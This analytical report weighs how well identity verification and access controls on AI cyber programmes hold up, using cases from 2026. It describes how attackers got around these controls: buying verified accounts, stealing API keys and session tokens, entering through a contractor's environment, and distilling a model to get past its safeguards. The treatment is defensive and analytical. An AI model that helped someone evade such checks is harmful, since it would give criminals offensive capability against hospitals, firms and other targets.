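A monitor that only checks whether a log contains a scope file or report would also provide very little evidence of whether the work is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation that kept a scope file for each target and had its agents merge their findings into a report, much as a testing firm would. GTG-1002 also had Claude document its attacks, but those files recorded stolen passwords and data. A reviewer who reads a report can look for advice on repairs, which a client would expect and an intruder has no use for.

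### Forged and borrowed identities

Criminals have sold forged identity documents on a large scale. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, a February 2026 press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a website that sold pictures of fake passports and driver's licences. Customers generated at least 10,000 of them between about 2021 and 2024, and could choose passports from about 56 countries besides the United States. The pictures fooled banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that accepted a scan or photograph as proof of identity. Anthropic asks for the physical document and may ask for a live selfie, which should make a bought picture much less useful.

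A live selfie check doesn't stop a document's real owner from verifying an account for someone else for pay. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng found that resellers paid Indonesians to open and verify Claude accounts for buyers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer the service. One woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar, for opening an account and buying a subscription with an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. A student who recruited about 20 others received 20,000 rupiah for each completed job, and the recruit received 30,000. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts. The student said that some devices showed a face check and that a failed check ended the job, so the check did stop some registrations.

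These buyers seem to be mainly software developers who want a better coding tool, and nothing in Cheng's account suggests that the resellers sought cyber approval. But an attacker could buy access the same way. Qian (2026) argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that every barrier the American companies have added, from phone verification to live face checks, has created a market for getting around it.

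DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* relays a South Korean newspaper's report that resellers also use front companies outside China, some of them American, to get business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. If this third-hand account is right, a business registration alone is weak evidence of who will use the model.

A ban doesn't achieve much when attackers can easily obtain new identities. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the operators had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool and moved their traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biologists covert access to Anthropic's models. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

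A professional record is harder to replace. Anthropic's route for smaller testing firms requires a year-old registration, certified testers and evidence of recent client work, and a criminal who is banned can't replace all of that for three dollars. This is a good reason to ask for more than a passport, even though honest newcomers find the extra evidence hard to provide. Attackers can more easily pose as legitimate applicants for Defense Access, because an individual only has to pass an identity check and describe their work.

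Some criminals have genuine bug bounty records. ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. A suspected affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. If true, the affiliate could have shown a reviewer real payments for real flaws. A bounty record mainly shows skill, but it is still useful evidence because most people who earn bounties presumably don't extort the companies that pay them.

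Okta, a company that sells login software, recommends that AI providers require new users to set up a passkey, a phishing-resistant replacement for a password. Okta had not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracked. It argues that they would make automated registration uneconomic, but concedes that they won't stop a determined person from opening an account. The Indonesian recruits worked by hand, so a passkey would hinder that trade less than it would hinder bots.

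### Stolen accounts and keys

A thief who takes over an approved account doesn't have to pass verification. According to Anthropic, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI API keys from the companies they attacked and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A single French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, mostly European political parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers, and gained internal access to at least 14. All the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's, and as far as is publicly known, neither case involved a verified customer.

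Stolen keys also hide the attacker, because the activity appears under the owner's name. If the thief has the testing firm's key, the firm's approval makes his exploits look normal, and any flag goes on the firm's record. Even if an account monitor correctly identifies the traffic as malicious, the firm could be penalised for the thief's activity and lose its access in the middle of a client's test.

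The login rules that both companies impose on approved users stop some thefts but not others.

| What the thief has | What stops him | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| A password from a fake login page | A hardware key or other phishing-resistant login | A thief who copies a session after the user has logged in |
| A copied session token | A short session, or a restriction to approved network addresses | Use before the token expires, or from inside the approved network |
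| A long-lived API key | Turning such keys off or making them expire | Theft of each new credential from a machine he still controls |
| Control of the user's computer | Managed devices, malware protection and monitoring of unusual use | An intruder whom none of these detects |

After a user logs in, the service gives their browser or app a session token so they don't have to log in again for every request. According to Gizmodo, someone who copies the token before it expires can use the logged-in session without the password or second factor. A hardware key protects the login very well, but it doesn't prevent this theft because the token is stolen after login.

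Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic lets Defense Access customers use API keys that last up to seven days. With such keys, the affiliates would have had to steal at least two replacements to continue their attacks for three weeks. Okta recommends replacing keys with access tokens that expire quickly and carry only the permissions a program needs. It thinks any token that someone can copy into a file will eventually be for sale.

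Short-lived credentials work best against thieves who find a key in published code or buy one from a broker. They work much less well against an intruder who is still inside the customer's network, because the intruder can stay on the machine and wait for the next credential. Anthropic describes criminals who tricked people into installing fake AI tools that collected their session tokens. When the victim or the provider reset an account, the malware sent the thieves the new session.

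A testing firm should have malware protection on its devices, even though Anthropic requires it only for Specialized Access. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI announced new monitoring for unauthorised activity along with its hardware-key rule. The monitoring is sensible because a stolen session has already passed every login check.

### Partners and contractors

Only one case of outsiders using one of the restricted models has been publicly reported. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since. The group gathered information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web reports that its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

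Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's earlier practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment.

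Anthropic's statement confirms the investigation and where the alleged access took place, but the details of how the group got in come from Bloomberg's source. If the account is right, two protections failed. The model's location was predictable, and anyone who knew it could use the model with whatever access the contractor's environment provided, so the environment presumably didn't check whether each user had permission for this particular model.

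The group didn't use Mythos Preview for hacking, according to Bloomberg's source (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Anthropic later reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August. The harm therefore seems to have been small, but the model's safeguards may have had little to do with that. The members were apparently curious about new models, and a criminal with the same access might have behaved differently.

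The criminal group GTG-50020 tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its credentials, including production keys for several AI providers. It then used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways to do this, and Anthropic says they all failed. Anthropic also reports that other groups have targeted vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes to reach restricted models.

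The best defence against this route is to give named people permission to use a named model, instead of giving it to everyone who can log in to a partner's system. The CVP works roughly like this for customers. For its two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, and each of them has to meet the tier's security requirements. Approval also doesn't carry over to an organisation's other Anthropic accounts. These rules apply to customers, but the Mythos Preview group got in through a company that worked for Anthropic. A developer therefore has to hold its suppliers to rules at least as strict as those it sets for customers.

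### Professionals who turn to crime

Some attackers would pass every check because they are security professionals. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that two Americans, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, had pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with BlackCat ransomware in 2023. Goldberg had managed incident response at a security company, and Martin had negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims. With a third man, they attacked several American companies and collected about $1.2 million in bitcoin from one of them.

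The case didn't involve verified AI access, but it shows that entry checks can do little to block this route. Before the attacks, the two men would probably have had genuine documents, real employers and relevant experience. Background checks cover past offences, so they wouldn't identify an applicant who first offends after gaining access. Anthropic requires organisations to attest to background checks for its two higher tiers, but not for Defense Access, the tier an incident responder would normally use.

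A responder also has legitimate reasons to ask a model about ransomware, so a request made for an attack may not stand out. Her employer is best placed to notice one because it knows which clients have called for help. It could compare the model's logs with its open cases and ask about any work that doesn't match one. The same comparison catches an honest tester who strays onto the clinic's machine.

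The comparison works only if the attacker uses an account his employer can see. A criminal responder might well use a personal account, since Anthropic lets individuals apply for Defense Access. The developer would then have to detect the misuse from retained logs, which contain no list of clients, without the employer's help.

Attackers may also do some of the same work as legitimate vulnerability researchers. Two members of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, were computing students, and one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. The group ran several projects at once. In one, it searched a major security product for unknown flaws and tested them in its own laboratory. In another, it tried to break into governments' network equipment. Someone who reviewed only the laboratory work could reasonably have approved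 it. Anthropic could connect the projects because the members shared tools and infrastructure.

### Resale through an approved product

An approved customer could also build a product on its access and let other people use it. No public report describes this with verified cyber access, but resale of ordinary access is common. Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising cheap access to AI models. One of them, Poison Claude, sold subscriptions to Claude through its own interface, and a configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. The AI provider can see the reseller's account but not who wrote the prompt.

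The biology platform that Anthropic banned in May is a closer parallel. It served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and it used a zero-retention service to conceal their prompts. Its developer also used a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. An approved cyber product run this way would give unverified people access to a model with relaxed safeguards.

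Under its external-use rules, Anthropic accepts only arrangements in which a security firm's customers can't prompt the model or see its raw output. The firm has to explain how its service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a named company officer has to sign off on the application. If the firm later behaves differently, Anthropic can compare its logs with the written description. Without that description, it would be hard to tell a reseller with a dozen unrelated customers from a testing firm with a dozen clients.

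Anthropic requires a user who reaches Claude through another company's AI platform to link her account there and apply for the programme herself. The platform therefore can't pass its own approval on to her.

These rules work only if companies describe their products honestly, and a company set up to resell access would lie. Anthropic would then have to notice the lie before it could remove the company from the programme.

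### What happened to vetted hacking software

Companies vetted buyers of dual-use security tools long before AI developers did. The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, a program that red teams use to control computers they have broken into. Its maker, Fortra, screens customers before selling them a licence. Criminals got it anyway by removing the licence checks from older versions, and ransomware gangs used these cracked copies for years.

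In March 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group got a US court order to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. Microsoft had linked ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency identified 690 internet addresses connected with criminal use and got 593 taken down. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. This progress took lawsuits and an international police operation, which still didn't delete the program from criminals' computers.

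In July 2025, the developer of Shellter Elite, a tool that helps red teams get programs past antivirus software, said that an approved customer that had recently bought licences had leaked its copy. Criminals had been using the copy to spread malware that steals passwords. The developer said this was the first known leak since it introduced strict licensing in February 2023. Vetting therefore seems to have worked for more than two years, and it helped the developer identify the source of the leak and withhold the next version from that customer. But the developer learned of the misuse from outside researchers and couldn't take back the leaked copy.

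An AI developer has more control over access because it runs the model on its own or a partner's computers and can refuse to answer requests. A thief who copies an API key gets only permission to send requests, which the developer can cancel. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone at once, which the maker of a downloadable program could not have done.

Withdrawing access also has limits. The developer has to notice the misuse first, and the Mythos Preview group reportedly had access for at least two weeks. The attacker keeps any exploits the model has already written. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run it themselves, and the developer, like the makers of Cobalt Strike, could not withdraw their access.

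### Whether attackers have passed verification

As of December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have passed verification for the CVP or Daybreak. The Mythos Preview group bypassed the approval process, and the published cases of fraudulent and stolen accounts involve ordinary access.

The evidence that no impostor has passed verification is weak. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August, but until October the CVP covered only Opus and Sonnet models, which attackers did misuse. The current tiers are only a few months old. An impostor who passed would look like a defender, and a developer might have good reasons not to announce finding one. OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its identity checks for individual Blue accounts, but has not said whether the fault let in anyone the checks should have rejected.

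### How common attackers are among verified users

The invented service from the discussion of base rates has a million accounts, including 20,000 people who do legitimate security work and 100 attackers. If 15,000 of the security workers and five of the attackers pass verification, about one verified user in 3,000 is an attacker, compared with one in 10,000 among all accounts. Attackers are therefore more than three times as common in the verified group, even though 95% of them failed to get in. The five who passed also have access to the more permissive model.

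Verification still reduced the proportion of attackers, from one for every 200 people doing legitimate security work to one for every 3,000 verified defenders. The proportion is higher in the verified group than across all accounts only because most accounts belong to people who have nothing to do with security.

The result depends heavily on how many attackers get in and how many defenders do.

| Verified defenders | Verified attackers | Attackers in the verified group |
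|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 | 1 in 15,001 |
| 15,000 | 5 | 1 in 3,001 |
| 15,000 | 20 | 1 in 751 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1 in 1,001 |

Attackers make up a smaller share of the verified group than of the service as a whole if one of them gets verified, but a larger share if two do. The last row shows the effect of a programme that deters defenders but not attackers, for example by demanding documents that honest people are reluctant to hand over and criminals can rent. A stricter check reduces the share of attackers in the verified group only if it turns away a larger proportion of attackers than of defenders.

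Nobody outside the companies can replace these guesses with real numbers. Anthropic based its study of malicious cyber activity on 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, which suggests that a large service has at least hundreds of attackers. But the figure leaves out attackers Anthropic never caught, and Anthropic hasn't published the number of accounts to compare it with.

The harm each attacker can do matters as much as the number of attackers. If the permissive model lets a verified attacker do 19 times as much damage as an unverified one, the five attackers inside the programme cause as much total damage as the 95 outside it. The true multiple could be far lower, particularly for criminals who mostly reuse known techniques, or higher for someone who needs a new exploit that the general model would refuse to write.

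Developers therefore have good reason to monitor verified users closely, but not to suspend them automatically. Suppose a monitor flags four of the five attackers and wrongly flags 1% of the verified defenders. Of the 154 people flagged, 150 would be innocent, so automatic suspension would cut off more than 37 defenders for each attacker it stopped. For half of the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one defender in 3,750.

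But the group is small enough for people to examine the flags. If one reviewer spent an hour on each of the 154, it would take about four weeks. The developer also knows these users' employers and the work they described when they applied. A reviewer can compare a flagged session with that description, which isn't possible for an anonymous account.

The calculation counts every account as either honest or malicious, but a stolen account has an honest owner and a malicious user. If the five verified attackers were thieves using defenders' accounts, rejecting more applicants wouldn't remove any of them. Reviewers would have to look for a change in how an account is used, then return it to its owner.

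### Whether attackers need verified access at all

Critics of these programmes object that an attacker can download an open-weight model and avoid both verification and monitoring. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, access controls would delay attackers without stopping them, because an ability that first appears in a closed model in October would be available to anyone with enough computing power between the following February and May.

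The objection is strongest for attacks that need only the abilities models had last year. Anthropic says the attacks in its September report used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, and an open-weight model can probably help with much of that already. The criminal who wants to attack the hospital through a flaw that has been public for months may not need the best model either.

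Attackers nevertheless go to some trouble to use closed models. They steal keys, buy accounts from brokers and, in GTG-50020's case, attack dozens of companies in the hope of reaching an unreleased model. Stolen access is cheap and saves them from running their own hardware, so these efforts don't prove that they need the extra ability of closed models. Anthropic's reports also cover only attackers who use Claude, which leaves out those who are satisfied with open-weight models.

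A lead of several months still matters if software makers use it to fix flaws, as Project Glasswing intended, and their customers install the patches in time. The hospital has put off patching its file-transfer server, so it would gain little from the lead. Verified access could still help the hospital if the tester's exploit persuades the administrators to accept a night of downtime.

The length of the lead may also depend on access controls. Anthropic accuses Zhipu, the Chinese company whose GLM models Hugging Face used to investigate its intrusion, of trying to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models before releasing GLM 5.3. Zhipu allegedly used distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that Zhipu first targeted Fable, but its cyber safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose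 safeguards it considered weaker. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its account needs independent confirmation. If it is accurate, a fraudulently verified account would be especially useful for distillation, because the permissive model gives the answers that Fable withheld. A model trained on those answers could then help many attackers who never applied for access.
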